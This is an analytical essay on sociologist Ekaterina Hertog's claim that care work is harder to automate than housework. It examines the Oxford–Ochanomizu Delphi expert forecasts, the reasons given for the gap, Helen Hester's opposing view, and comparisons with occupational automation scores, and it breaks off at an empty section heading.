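# Ekaterina Hertog on why care work resists automation more than housework

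## Hertog's claim and the expert forecasts behind it

Ekaterina Hertog is a sociologist at the University of Oxford who studies how digital technology changes family life. She argues that machines and software can take over much more of people's unpaid housework than of the care they give to children and older relatives. She bases this on a forecasting exercise that she and her colleagues ran in 2020 and 2021, in which AI experts estimated that within ten years technology could save 44 percent of the time spent on housework such as cooking, cleaning and shopping, but only 28 percent of the time spent on care. Hertog and her Oxford colleague Lulu Shi state the claim in one sentence in *The dawn of domestic robots could dramatically cut gender inequality*, a 2023 article for general readers in The Conversation: "Care work, on the other hand, is harder to automate."

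Hertog is an associate professor who works on AI and society at two Oxford centres, the Institute for Ethics in AI and the Oxford Internet Institute. Her earlier research was on families, much of it in Japan; the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Dr Ekaterina Hertog* lists a book on never-married single mothers there and a study of a large Japanese matchmaking firm's records. The forecasts come from DomesticAI, a project she led in the UK while Nobuko Nagase, a labour economist at Ochanomizu University in Tokyo, led the Japanese side. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *DomesticAI*, the project aimed to estimate how much time new gadgets and apps could free from housework and care, and to find out how willing people are to let them into their private lives. The expert forecasts were part of the first aim.

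Before she had the data, Hertog predicted that AI would do more for routine chores than for care that involves social interaction. Her prediction appeared in the University of Oxford's *International collaboration will reveal AI's potential to transform unpaid domestic work*, which announced the project's £500,000 grant. The experts' forecasts later confirmed it. Her earlier prediction does not count much against the forecasts, since the experts supplied the numbers, though her team wrote the list of tasks and the questions.

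The results appeared in the journal PLOS ONE in February 2023. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first numerical forecasts for unpaid work at home. Its five authors are Vili Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute; Shi; Hertog; Nagase; and Yuji Ohta, also of Ochanomizu. The well-known forecasts that the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne made for paid jobs in 2013 inspired their work.

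### What the study measured

Unpaid domestic work is unpaid work at home that a household could in principle hand to a paid worker or replace with something bought. Statisticians call this test the third-party criterion. Cooking dinner meets it because you could pay somebody to do it for you, whereas eating dinner doesn't. According to figures that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite, unpaid domestic work takes up about 43 percent of the time that people aged 15 to 64 in the UK spend on all work and study, paid or unpaid.

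Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided this work into 17 tasks. Twelve are housework, which means looking after the home and its supplies. The other five are care work, which means looking after a person: physical childcare, teaching a child, interacting with a child, escorting a child outside the home, and caring for an adult.

The researchers asked the experts to estimate each task's automatability, meaning the share of the time now spent on it that technology could save, whether or not households adopt the technology. Hertog explained in her keynote at the Brookings Institution's *AI, Emerging Technologies, and the Division of Domestic Labor* (2023) that the starting point was the home as it already is, with its dishwashers and washing machines. A forecast of 47 percent for dish washing is therefore in addition to the time dishwashers already save. "Automation" covered any use of AI technology,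 so an app that reorders milk counts as much as a robot does. The instructions told the experts to consider only technical feasibility, but their written reasons suggest that many could not or would not do so.

### How the panel made its forecasts

The team identified 285 people in the UK and Japan with expertise in AI, in related fields such as robotics and computer vision, or in the business and social side of these technologies. It looked for similar numbers of women and men, and for people from universities, research and development (corporate labs and start-ups), and business (such as venture capital and marketing). Sixty-five agreed to take part, a little under a quarter. The deposited data file, *Domestic Artificial Intelligence Delphi Survey, 2020-2021* (Hertog, Nagase and colleagues, 2022), has answers from 29 experts in the UK and 36 in Japan.

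They used the Delphi method, a forecasting procedure developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The method is meant to provide some of the benefits of discussion without people conforming or deferring to whoever has the highest standing.

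The researchers used the first round to settle the questions. They drafted a list of tasks from two national time-use surveys, in which people keep a diary of what they do through the day. The British survey distinguished 93 domestic tasks and the Japanese one 27, so the list had to fit both and still make sense to an engineer. Ten of the experts, three in the UK and seven in Japan, commented on parts of the draft in interviews.

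In the second round, all 65 experts filled in an online survey. For each task, they saw a short description and the time that women and men currently spend on it. They then answered the question "what percentage of the time that currently goes into this task can be automated?" for five and ten years in the future, using a slider from 0 to 100 with no preset position. They also estimated what the automation would cost a household per year. The researchers then asked whoever had given the lowest and highest estimates for each task to explain them in writing. This produced 63 explanations, some a sentence long and some several paragraphs.

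For the third round, the team translated the explanations into English and Japanese, removed the names, and sent them to the experts with a statistical summary of everyone's answers. The explanations all came from outliers, since only they had been required to give any. Fifty-seven of the 65 experts then changed at least some of their estimates. For the ten-year forecasts, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers scatter around their average, fell by about a seventh, from 27.92 to 23.89 points, averaged over all the tasks. The estimates still varied widely, and it is unclear from these figures whether the experts moved closer because they learned from each other or only because they disliked standing far from the group.

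### The estimates, task by task

Averaged over all 17 tasks, the panel expected that technology could save 27 percent of the time spent on a task within five years and 39 percent within ten. The table orders the tasks by their ten-year estimates, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the ten-year answers.

| Task | Group | Five years (%) | Ten years (%) | Scatter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
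| Grocery shopping | Housework | 45.3 | 59.3 | 23.4 |
| Using services | Housework | 36.9 | 51.6 | 20.4 |
| Shopping other than groceries | Housework | 39.2 | 50.2 | 22.7 |
| Dish washing | Housework | 33.3 | 46.9 | 26.3 |
| Household cleaning | Housework | 33.6 | 46.2 | 23.3 |
| Cooking | Housework | 32.5 | 46.1 | 23.1 |
| Ironing and folding | Housework | 30.7 | 43.5 | 25.7 |
| Laundry | Housework | 28.7 | 43.0 | 23.8 |
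| Gardening | Housework | 27.2 | 39.6 | 21.7 |
| Teaching a child | Care work | 27.4 | 39.6 | 22.2 |
| Household and car maintenance | Housework | 24.9 | 36.1 | 21.6 |
| Caring for an adult | Care work | 23.8 | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Pet care | Housework | 21.1 | 31.7 | 18.6 |
| Making and mending clothes | Housework | 21.5 | 29.1 | 24.9 |
| Escorting a child outside the home | Care work | 14.1 | 23.6 | 15.1 |
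| Interacting with a child | Care work | 14.7 | 22.3 | 17.7 |
| Physical childcare | Care work | 12.3 | 20.8 | 12.9 |

The forecasts for housework and care tasks overlap, although their averages are 44 and 28 percent. Teaching a child ties with gardening at 39.6 percent and ranks above household and car maintenance. Caring for an adult, at 34.8 percent, ranks above pet care (31.7) and making and mending clothes (29.1). Differences of a few points between these tasks mean little, because with 65 answers and this much scatter, each task's average would have a standard error of roughly two or three points even if the experts were a random sample, which they are not.

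The 28 percent average also doesn't describe any single care task well. Without teaching, the average of the other four tasks falls to about 25 percent. The lowest figures, at 21 to 24 percent each, are for three tasks done with children: physical childcare, interacting with a child, and escorting a child outside the home. These three account for 64 of the 77 percentage points by which the five care tasks, added together, fall below the housework average. Teaching and adult care average 37 percent, about six points below housework, compared with fifteen points for all five care tasks.

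The forecasts support Hertog's claim firmly for the hands-on care of children, but much less firmly for the care of older relatives. In their discussion, Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn policy makers that the potential for automation is weaker in care, "especially adult care". Their own estimates do not support that emphasis, since adult care is the second most automatable of the five care tasks, fourteen points above physical childcare.

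Three housework tasks with high forecasts also account for part of the gap. The two kinds of shopping and using services average 54 percent, and without them the other nine housework tasks average 40 percent. That is still well above the average for care, but almost exactly the figure for teaching a child. Pet care is counted as housework, though it arguably belongs under care because it involves looking after a living creature. Moving it would change the averages very little, to 45 percent for housework and 29 percent for care.

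The scatter column supports the claim. Experts disagreed least about physical childcare, the task they rated lowest, and next least about escorting a child. The low averages explain some of this agreement, because nobody can answer below zero, which leaves less room for spread. But they can't explain all of it, because mending clothes also has a fairly low average and has one of the widest scatters of any task.

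Hertog claims that care work is harder to automate than housework, but only as a matter of degree. In her Brookings keynote, she pointed out that the panel expected sizeable time savings in every task, including about a fifth of the time even for physical childcare.

### Where the experts disagreed

Individual experts' estimates of how much time technology could save on an average task within ten years ranged from 9 to 72 percent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had recruited a mixed panel partly to see whether such differences follow people's backgrounds, and to some extent they do.

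Experts in the UK gave higher estimates than experts in Japan, at 42 percent against 36 over ten years and 32 against 24 over five. The authors put the ten-year difference at 33 percent, which must be a slip, because 42 is only about 17 percent higher than 36. The five-year figures differ by a third. The authors tentatively suggest that public attitudes may explain the difference between the countries. In a 2017 survey, 63 percent of British respondents agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, while 23 percent did in a Japanese survey two years later that used a slightly different answer scale. People who associate technology with replacing labour may expect it to replace more labour at home. But the British and Japanese experts did not explain their forecasts in noticeably different ways.

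British men's ten-year forecasts averaged 45.6 percent and British women's 38.0, while Japanese women's averaged 37.5 and Japanese men's 35.3. The difference between the countries came almost entirely from the men, whose averages were about ten points apart, compared with half a point for the women. In the UK, men were significantly more optimistic than women, which fits other research on attitudes to technology. In Japan, women were more optimistic than men, and across the whole panel the two effects roughly cancelled out.

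The authors suggest that the Japanese men were so pessimistic because many of them may know little about domestic work. Working-age men in Japan spend 18 percent as much time on it as women do, compared with 56 percent in the UK, and in a 2016 survey only 52 percent of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any. A man whose wife runs the home may see little need for machines to do the work. The written explanations give this some support, since the Japanese men cited low demand given the high cost, whereas one Japanese woman pointed out that people already pay high prices for good vacuum cleaners and rice cookers. Hertog repeated the suggestion, again as a guess, in an email interview for Leon's *AI experts predict 39% of household chores could be automated*.

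The explanation is a plausible guess, but the evidence for it is thin. The gap between Japanese men and women is about two points over ten years and four over five, and the authors do not describe it as statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the ten-point gap between Japanese and British men, but those groups may differ in other ways, including age, which the authors mention.

Ten-year forecasts also varied by profession, averaging 42 percent among business experts, 40 among academics and 35 among people in research and development. Most academics' answers lay between 0 and 40 percent, but a minority went above 90, perhaps because the category includes both sceptical social scientists and enthusiastic heads of machine-learning groups. Business experts chose 50 percent unusually often, which the authors read as possible indecision. People in research and development, who are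 closest to building the technology, may have given the lowest forecasts because they know better than the others what is hard, or because they are generalising from their own difficulties.

The experts disagreed mostly about how far automation will go overall. They broadly agreed on which tasks would be easier or harder to automate, so their ranking of tasks is more reliable than their percentages. Their disagreement does little to weaken Hertog's claim about care, because the claim depends only on the ranking.

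### Limits of the forecasts

The researchers found candidates for the panel through media reports, conference speaker lists, their own networks and other experts' recommendations, and more than three quarters of those candidates did not take part. Sixty-five members is a large panel for a Delphi study, but because they were not a random sample, their views cannot be generalized to AI experts as a whole.

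A less obvious limit is that every task counts equally in the averages, however long it takes. Oxford's press office overlooked this when it announced, in *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*, that four in ten hours of housework and care could be automated. The 39 percent is an average over tasks, in which mending clothes counts as much as cooking. By the panel's figures, a parent who spends 10 hours a week on cooking and cleaning and 20 on physical childcare could save about 9 of those 30 hours, or 29 percent. A couple with no children who spend a lot of time on grocery shopping could save a much larger share. The averages of 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care have the same weakness, since nobody divides their week evenly among twelve kinds of housework or five kinds of care.

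The forecasts also cover only the work that technology takes away, not any new work it creates. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give an example of such work that is relevant to the high figure for teaching. When British schools moved online during the pandemic, many carers, especially women, also became unpaid teaching assistants and IT support.

Finally, the experts gave their answers between September 2020 and June 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The five-year forecast period has already ended, and the ten-year one runs to 2030 or 2031. The estimates for teaching a child and interacting with a child are the most likely to be out of date, because much of that work is talking. Those for physical childcare are less likely to be, because chatbots can't do physical tasks such as bathing a baby.

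## The reasons given for the gap

Hertog has explained the low forecasts for care in interviews and essays, and some of the experts explained their own forecasts in writing. Hertog's explanations are partly about whether machines can do the work, such as handling a baby safely, while most of the experts' reasons were about what people would accept. Better engineering may remove a technical obstacle, but parents may still object to a robot nanny however well it works.

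### Handling a child safely

In an email interview with Courthouse News when the forecasts came out in February 2023, Hertog gave two reasons for the low figure for physical childcare. One was that looking after young children involves "very intimate physical tasks", such as bathing a baby, for which she thought the experts might have imagined safety standards "much harder to achieve compared to, say, cleaning a floor". She introduced this with "one could speculate", so she was guessing at the experts' thinking.

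Her point is about safety more than skill. She does not mention dexterity (fine control of the hands) in that interview, and neither does the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *40% of time spent on chores could be automated within 10 years* (Hertog, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Something close to it appears in *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?* (Hertog and Hollis, 2022), an essay she wrote for the British Academy with Helena Hollis, a researcher in information studies. The essay quotes the inventor in a 1957 novel by Robert Heinlein, who counts changing a nappy and replacing a typewriter ribbon among the "really hard jobs" for a household robot. But it uses the passage to show how far off such a machine is, and doesn't argue that care needs more dexterity than housework.

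Whether a robot is safe enough depends on how often it fails and how much failure people will accept. If a floor-cleaning robot makes one serious mistake in every thousand uses, a household that runs it every day would get one badly cleaned room about every three years, which few people would mind. A robot that bathed a baby every day and failed at the same rate would cause an accident about every three years, and nobody would buy it.

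Intimate handling can't explain the whole pattern of forecasts, though. Interacting with a child involves much less of it than bathing one, yet the panel's forecasts for interaction and physical childcare were almost equally low, at 22 and 21 percent. Its forecast for adult care, which can involve washing and dressing, was higher, at 35 percent.

In the BBC's *Robots to do 39% of domestic chores by 2033, say experts*, Hertog also named a technical obstacle that affects the home in general. She compared homes with the streets that self-driving cars had struggled with for decades, because both are unpredictable. That would hold back cleaning robots as well as care robots, so it doesn't by itself explain why the estimate for care was lower. Looking after children is surely less predictable than cleaning floors, which could explain the gap, but she did not make that argument to the BBC.

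### Company and conversation

Hertog's other reason in the email interview, as Courthouse News paraphrases it, was that machines cannot easily rival the social interaction that caregivers provide. A month later, Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues gave a similar reason in *The future of unpaid work* (2023), her second study of domestic automation. They argued that machines do best at routine tasks in predictable surroundings, so vacuuming should be easy to automate, while algorithms for care that involves human interaction are "probably more challenging to design". Hertog's co-author Shi drew the same contrast in *The Future of Housework* (2025), a joint talk with Oda, calling housework "more routine work".

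This is a claim about what machines can do, and the panel's forecasts fit it only partly. Hertog and colleagues expected cooking from scratch to be hard to automate too, because it is creative, but the panel gave it 46 percent, the same as cleaning. Teaching a child is plainly interactive, but the panel gave it 40 percent.

Elsewhere Hertog worries about what people will lose if machines do take over care. Hertog and Hollis write that if automated systems replace older people's carers, the "hard-to-quantify human component of care" could disappear, with lasting effects on older people. They see a similar danger even before care robots become common, when software schedules and monitors human carers as if only speed mattered. In the email interview Hertog warned that family relations may change, "and not necessarily in good ways", if technologies take over the more social kinds of domestic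 work.

These warnings make sense only if machines could do at least some of the work. They are reasons not to automate care, but they give little reason to think it can't be automated. They also show that measures of automatability leave out what the person receiving care might lose. If a machine feeds an elderly man, a forecast of time saved counts half an hour saved, even if that was the only time he talked to anyone that day.

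### Privacy and consent

Hertog told the BBC that society is not prepared for the "wholesale onslaught on privacy" that would come with devices listening to people at home. But automating housework raises privacy problems too. Hertog and Hollis point out that data from a cleaning robot could reveal how many people live in a home and when they clean it. In her talk, Shi described leaked pictures taken by robot vacuum cleaners, some showing people on the toilet.

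Hertog and Hollis consider privacy a more serious concern in care than in housework because some people who receive care cannot consent to the risk. An adult who buys a robot vacuum cleaner can choose to take that risk, but a baby or somebody with advanced dementia cannot. In a profile for Oxford Sparks, the university's public science site, Hertog gives the example of children, whose data household devices may collect without their consent.

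Shi also told her audience that she and her partner chose a simple radio baby monitor after finding that strangers can easily hack into smart ones and talk to the baby. The smart monitors presumably worked, but the couple did not trust them. Such distrust seems widespread. Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, reports that support for workplace robots is growing while trust in robots as caregivers remains low.

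Hertog presents privacy and consent mainly as risks that policy makers should address. She does not offer them as the explanation for the panel's forecasts, but some of the experts gave privacy as a reason.

### What the experts wrote

The researchers had told the experts to judge only technical feasibility. Some kept to this, including one who thought it "unlikely that the technology will improve dramatically in the next five years". But Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that most of the reasons experts wrote for thinking care hard to automate were not technical. Experts doubted that people would accept leaving childcare to machines, and raised concerns about the effects on the child's development and the family's privacy. One called the task in question "the very last thing society will ever accept as suitable for automated services".

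Experts also mentioned what the child would think of automated care, but none mentioned what an elderly adult would think. This may partly explain why the estimate for adult care was fourteen points higher than for physical childcare, since an expert who doesn't consider an older person's objections has one less reason to give a low estimate.

Experts cited cost as a reason across tasks. One thought that machines could do most manual tasks in surroundings designed to suit them, and that the real obstacle was expense. The survey asked about yearly costs, which may have prompted experts to think about them. But cost can explain the gap only if machines for care would be more expensive than machines for housework, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues do not report the cost estimates task by task.

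The written explanations are weak evidence. If the 63 explanations were spread evenly over the tasks, and between low and high estimates, only about nine would explain a low estimate for a care task, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues don't say how many gave each kind of reason. But these few may have influenced many experts, because the whole panel received them before the final round. An expert who had followed the instructions until then would have read that society will never accept machines for care work, and might well have lowered an estimate.

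### Whether 28 percent measures what machines can do

Each expert gave a single number per task and time horizon, so readers can't separate judgments of feasibility from judgments of acceptability. An expert might believe that technology could save half the time spent on a care task, but that families would accept only half of that saving. Under the instructions, she should answer 50 percent. If she answers 25 percent, her answer is indistinguishable from that of a colleague who thinks technology could save only a quarter of the time.

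The 28 percent average for care probably combines technical and non-technical judgments, so it isn't a measure of what machines can do. As an estimate of that, it is more likely to be too low than too high, because the non-technical reasons experts gave for low care scores all counted against automation. Experts also lowered their housework scores because of cost and weak demand, but objections about a child's development apply only to care. The purely technical gap is therefore probably smaller than the sixteen points between the two averages, though the data can't show by how much.

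Thinking about the technology alone does not necessarily lead to higher forecasts. Experts in research and development were the most likely to give confident technical predictions in their explanations, but their forecasts were the lowest of the three professions. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report this difference only for all tasks together, so it is unclear whether these experts saw a smaller gap between housework and care.

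Lehdonvirta and colleagues noticed that the experts had ignored the instructions, but side with them. They argue that forecasts about the future of work are "never merely technical predictions but socio-technical forecasts". Household budgets, social norms and ideas about who should do the housework influence what engineers try to build. They cite Japan, where households are more likely to own a dishwasher if the woman earns more, while the man's income makes no such difference. One of the experts made much the same argument. "I know you said not to consider whether people would want the tasks automating", this expert wrote, but what companies bring to market depends on what people are likely to use. Hertog (2024), in *International Women's Day 2024*, has since added that useful household technologies may never appear "for social rather than technical reasons", for instance because the people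 who decide what to develop pay somebody else to do their housework.

This defence of the experts is convincing. If no parent wants a bathing robot, no company will spend years making one safe, and in 2030 there won't be one. But it makes the 28 percent an estimate of what developers will have built by about 2030 given what people want, and a change in attitudes could raise it as much as a better robot could. Lehdonvirta and colleagues do not keep to this reading, since they also call their figures "estimates of where the technical frontiers lie".

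Hertog's phrase "harder to automate" has the same ambiguity between what can be automated and what should be. In her second study, Hertog and colleagues say they do not address whether everything that can be automated should be. The title of a Bruegel podcast on which she discussed her research, *Can/Should robots look after the young and the old?*, also separates the two questions, but the panel's forecasts do not.

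### Hester's opposing view

Helen Hester, a professor of gender, technology and cultural politics at the University of West London, thinks machines are taking over the wrong part of domestic work. In *The Automated Heart*, Hester (2024) argues that smart home devices can already perform emotional labour but not manual housework. She defines emotional labour as work with other people that produces feelings in them, such as comforting a parent or playing with a child.

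Hester's main example is Jibo, a small talking robot that its makers advertised in 2014 as the first family robot. It went on sale in 2017 for about $900 but could do little of what the advertisement had promised, and couldn't even read a bedtime story. Yet when its makers announced in 2019 that they would shut down its servers, owners campaigned to save it and mourned it online. Hester also draws on the media scholar Leopoldina Fortunati, who observed that parents leave children with the television or the computer so that they can cook and clean. Hester concludes that we have inadvertently automated quality time instead of drudgery.

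This challenges one of Hertog's reasons, that machines cannot easily rival a caregiver's company. It does not challenge the point about safe handling, since Hester agrees that much domestic labour still depends on human hands. She does not dispute the worries about privacy either, and describes the smart home as largely a way for companies to collect data.

The owners' grief is evidence that people can grow attached to a machine, but not that the machine did any of the work of a parent or a friend. Television is the better example because it frees a parent's time, as Hester says from experience with three small children. That counts as automating childcare if the television does what the parent would have done, but not if the child simply gets less attention. Hester says that whether robots "really" perform emotional labour depends on whether one thinks the feeling has to be mutual.

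The other half of her claim, about manual housework, is becoming dated. Benjie Holson, who designed challenges for humanoid robots, told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest to take a year or more, but robots completed almost all of the challenges within three months. But ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls helpful, lifelike home robots "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer.

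Hester would like robots to take on more physical care, such as lifting, bathing and dressing, so that carers have time to talk. She cites a 2013 survey in which 86 percent of nurses had left some care undone on their last shift for lack of time, most often comforting or talking with patients. She adds that such machines could spare people physical intimacy they may not want. Hertog thinks machines will struggle to take over bathing a baby partly because it is intimate, but an adult who dislikes being washed by a stranger might prefer a machine for the same reason.

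## How the claim compares with forecasts for paid jobs

Paid cleaners, childminders and home carers do much the same work that families do unpaid, so forecasts for their jobs are another way to test Hertog's claim. Hertog and colleagues made this comparison in her second study, using three sets of automation scores that other researchers had given to paid occupations. Two of the sets put cleaning and childcare much further apart than the expert panel did, and the third puts them almost level. The sets differ more because of how researchers calculated the scores than because of the work itself.

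### Frey and Osborne's forecasts for 702 jobs

All three sets go back to *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher. Frey and Osborne wanted to know which American jobs computers and robots could take over. The paper became a journal article in 2017.

Economists had usually answered such questions by separating routine from non-routine work. Routine tasks follow rules that a programmer can write down, whereas nobody understands non-routine tasks well enough to put them into code. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who set out this distinction in 2003, gave driving through city traffic as an example of non-routine work. In 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that machines could now learn a lot of non-routine work from data, and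 that the distinction no longer predicted what computers could do.

Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" names three technical bottlenecks to automating jobs. The first is perception and manipulation, which covers recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. The second is creative intelligence, the ability to come up with ideas that are both new and valuable. The third is social intelligence, which people need for negotiating, persuading and caring for others.

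Frey and Osborne met with a group of machine-learning researchers and read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, and 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about labelling.

O*NET rates occupations on many characteristics, and Frey and Osborne picked nine that correspond to their bottlenecks, including manual dexterity, originality, and "assisting and caring for others". An algorithm learned how the 70 labels varied with these nine ratings and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation. As a check, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. It scored about 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.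 So the researchers had labelled jobs consistently, though this check could not test whether the labels were correct.

Jobs with a probability of automation above 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of US employment. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many would be.

Childcare workers scored 0.084, and janitors and cleaners scored 0.66. These scores support Hertog less strongly than they seem to, because the researchers' own labels did not separate childcare workers from maids. The labels were a yes-or-no choice, and the researchers marked both jobs as not automatable. The algorithm, which was designed to override labels that did not fit the general pattern, kept childcare workers low but raised maids to 0.69.

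Frey and Osborne also had a good reason for their label for maids. They point out that most homes are "unstructured", full of irregular objects and cluttered spaces, whereas supermarkets and hospitals are designed so that large wheeled objects can move around. Hertog and Shi call housework routine, but it is repetitive rather than routine in the economists' sense, since nobody can write down rules for tidying a living room that looks different every evening.

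The nine ratings also bear on Hertog's two explanations for the low forecasts for care work, the need for safe handling and for company. Occupations with a low probability of automation averaged 48 for assisting and caring for others, while those with a high probability averaged 34. For manual dexterity, the low-probability occupations averaged 22 and the high-probability ones 36. This suggests that childcare's automation score was low more because of its social side than because of the manual skill it requires. It doesn't count against Hertog's point about safety, because none of the nine ratings measures how much harm a mistake would do.

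### Applying the scores to unpaid work

Hertog and colleagues matched 19 unpaid tasks to paid occupations. They mostly followed a method that statisticians use to put a money value on unpaid work, in which an hour of cooking at home is valued at a cook's hourly wage. They used the occupation's automation score instead of its wage, and averaged the scores when they had matched a task to several occupations.

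Hertog and colleagues used three sets of automation scores for paid jobs. The first was Frey and Osborne's. The second came from the Nomura Research Institute in Japan, which had applied Frey and Osborne's method to a database of 601 Japanese occupations. The third came from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and covered 369 occupations in England in 2017. The first two sets give the probability that a machine could do the whole job, while Hertog and colleagues read the ONS scores as the share of the job that could be automated.

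They then calculated how much time each task would take after automation:

time left = time now × (1 − score)

Frey and Osborne give cleaning a score of 0.66. At that score, an hour's cleaning would take about 20 minutes (60 × 0.34), saving about 40 minutes. The table lists the scores for three tasks, with the minutes saved per hour in brackets.

| Task | Frey and Osborne | Nomura | ONS |
|---|---|---|---|
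| Cleaning | 0.660 (40) | 0.995 (60) | 0.681 (41) |
| Childcare | 0.084 (5) | 0.003 (under 1) | 0.558 (33) |
| Adult care | 0.520 (31) | 0.060 (4) | 0.538 (32) |

By the expert panel's ten-year forecasts, the savings would be about 28 minutes for cleaning, 12 for physical childcare and 21 for adult care.

The same disagreement appears across the whole list. The simple average for the 13 housework tasks is 0.71 on Frey and Osborne's scores, 0.70 on Nomura's and 0.63 on the ONS's. The six care tasks average 0.27, 0.16 and 0.57. The gap between housework and care is therefore 43 points on Frey and Osborne's scores, 54 on Nomura's and about 5 on the ONS's, where childcare is easier to automate than gardening. The gap in the panel's forecasts is 16 points.

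The comparison is least settled for care of older relatives. Frey and Osborne's score of 0.52 for adult care averages two quite different jobs, medical assistants (0.30) and personal care aides (0.74). Personal care aides are probably the closer match to someone looking after a parent at home. If Hertog and colleagues had used only that job, adult care would have scored higher than janitors and appeared easier to automate than cleaning. If they had used only home health aides, another plausible match, it would have scored 0.39.

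Nomura's figure for the same task is 0.06. Both sets of forecasts used the same method, so Hertog and colleagues attribute the differences to how the American and Japanese databases describe jobs. They may be right, but a forecast that moves from 0.52 to 0.06 when the job description changes is a poor guide to what machines can do for older people.

Some of the other matches are poor. Escorting a child scores 0.775 on Frey and Osborne's numbers, far above the panel's 24 percent, because Hertog and colleagues matched it to taxi drivers and cleaners. A self-driving taxi could do the driving, but it couldn't help a young child cross the road. Hertog and colleagues also gave shopping the scores of cleaners and maids. How easily a machine can mop a floor has no bearing on how much time people save by ordering groceries online, though a housekeeper's wage may be a sensible price for an hour's shopping.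 So the comparison can't test the panel's highest forecast, which was for grocery shopping.

It also cannot distinguish between most kinds of childcare. Physical care, teaching, interacting with a child and accompanying one all get the score for childcare workers, so it doesn't show the large difference that the panel saw between teaching a child and physical care.

### Why the ONS scores are so close together

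The ONS scores are based on a reasonable objection to Frey and Osborne. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued in a 2016 study for the OECD that machines take over tasks and rarely whole occupations. People with the same job title also do different tasks. Frey and Osborne rated retail assistants as highly automatable, for example, yet only 4 percent of them work without social interaction. When Arntz and her co-authors accounted for the tasks that individual workers reported, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 percent across 21 countries.

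The accounting firm PwC agreed with the objection but thought the OECD model lowered the estimate too much. Using different predictors, PwC put 30 percent of UK jobs at high risk. The ONS followed the OECD approach and got 7.4 percent for England in 2017, whereas Frey and Osborne's method gives 35 percent on UK data.

To build its scores, the ONS began with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and assigned them to 8,892 people in a UK survey of adult skills, which records what people do at work. It then used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, to find how the probability changed with the characteristics of a job. This gave each person a new probability based on their own work. But the survey was too small for detailed results, so the ONS used a second regression to extend the probabilities to a much larger labour survey.

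That larger survey doesn't record tasks, so the second regression had to use variables found in both surveys, such as broad occupational group, education, age, sex, industry and part-time work. The score for childminders therefore reflects who they are and what sector they work in, and only very indirectly what they do with children. The British classification puts childminders and home carers in the same broad group, which probably helps explain why their scores are only two points apart.

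Predictions of this kind also cluster in the middle of the scale. Athow (2020), writing from the ONS to the MP Stephen Timms, gave a range from about 18 percent for medical practitioners to 72 percent for waiters and waitresses. The 12-point gap between cleaning and childcare is nearly a quarter of that range, so it is a larger difference in relative terms than 12 points would be on Frey and Osborne's scale. Even so, childcare is nearer the top of the ONS range than the bottom.

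Frey and Osborne's group labelled waiters as not automatable, but the algorithm gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. The ONS started from that figure and ranked waiters as the most automatable occupation in England.

For these reasons the ONS scores are weak evidence against Hertog's claim, although they are the only set of the three meant to measure a share of the work. The other two sets don't independently confirm the claim. Nomura's scores and the ONS's both start from Frey and Osborne's work, so a mistake in the original labels or in the choice of the nine ratings could affect all three. One of those ratings is how much a job involves caring for others, which Frey and Osborne included because they already believed care was hard to automate.

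### Reading a probability as time saved

Frey and Osborne's 0.084 is the probability that a machine could do a childcare worker's entire job, not a forecast that parents will save 8.4 percent of their time. Hertog and colleagues acknowledge this but still use the probabilities as shares of time. They argue that the two are equivalent over a large number of activities if no single activity takes up much of the total time. If a hundred equally long chores each have a 60 percent chance of disappearing, about sixty will probably disappear, saving about 60 percent of the time.

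This argument works reasonably well for a long list of separate chores. But nine of the 19 tasks use the scores for cleaners or childcare workers, so those nine scores aren't independent. And for the parent of a baby, one kind of activity certainly dominates. The argument also applies only to totals, so it can't justify the five minutes in the table or any other figure for a single task.

A probability of full automation also leaves out partial help, as Frey and Osborne themselves say. If technology still saved a fifth of the time on tasks it couldn't take over completely, the expected saving on an hour of childcare would be 0.084 + (0.916 × 0.2), or about 27 percent, which is 16 minutes instead of 5. For cleaning, it would rise only from 40 minutes to 44. The gap would shrink from 35 minutes to 28, and it would shrink further if partial help saved more time. Hertog and colleagues' method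 therefore probably overstates how far childcare lags behind when they apply it to the Frey and Osborne or Nomura scores.

Hertog and colleagues estimate that automation could save 50 to 60 percent of the time spent on unpaid domestic work. On an average weekday, that would save women aged 20 to 59 who do such work about three and a half hours in Japan and three in the UK. Men would save just under an hour in Japan and an hour and a half in the UK. Hertog and colleagues warn that the scores may be too high for homes, because a business can spread the cost of a machine over far more work than a household can.

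All three sets of scores produce roughly this total, but they differ on care. The ONS scores give larger time savings for childcare and smaller ones for some housework, and these differences largely cancel out in the total. They still matter for estimates about parents. Hertog and colleagues also estimated the share of women without paid work who could take a part-time job if automation freed enough of their day. For Japanese women in their twenties and thirties, the estimate is 2 to 4 percent with the Frey and Osborne or Nomura scores and 4 to 9 percent with the ONS scores, because these rate much more childcare as automatable.

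### Forecasts since generative AI

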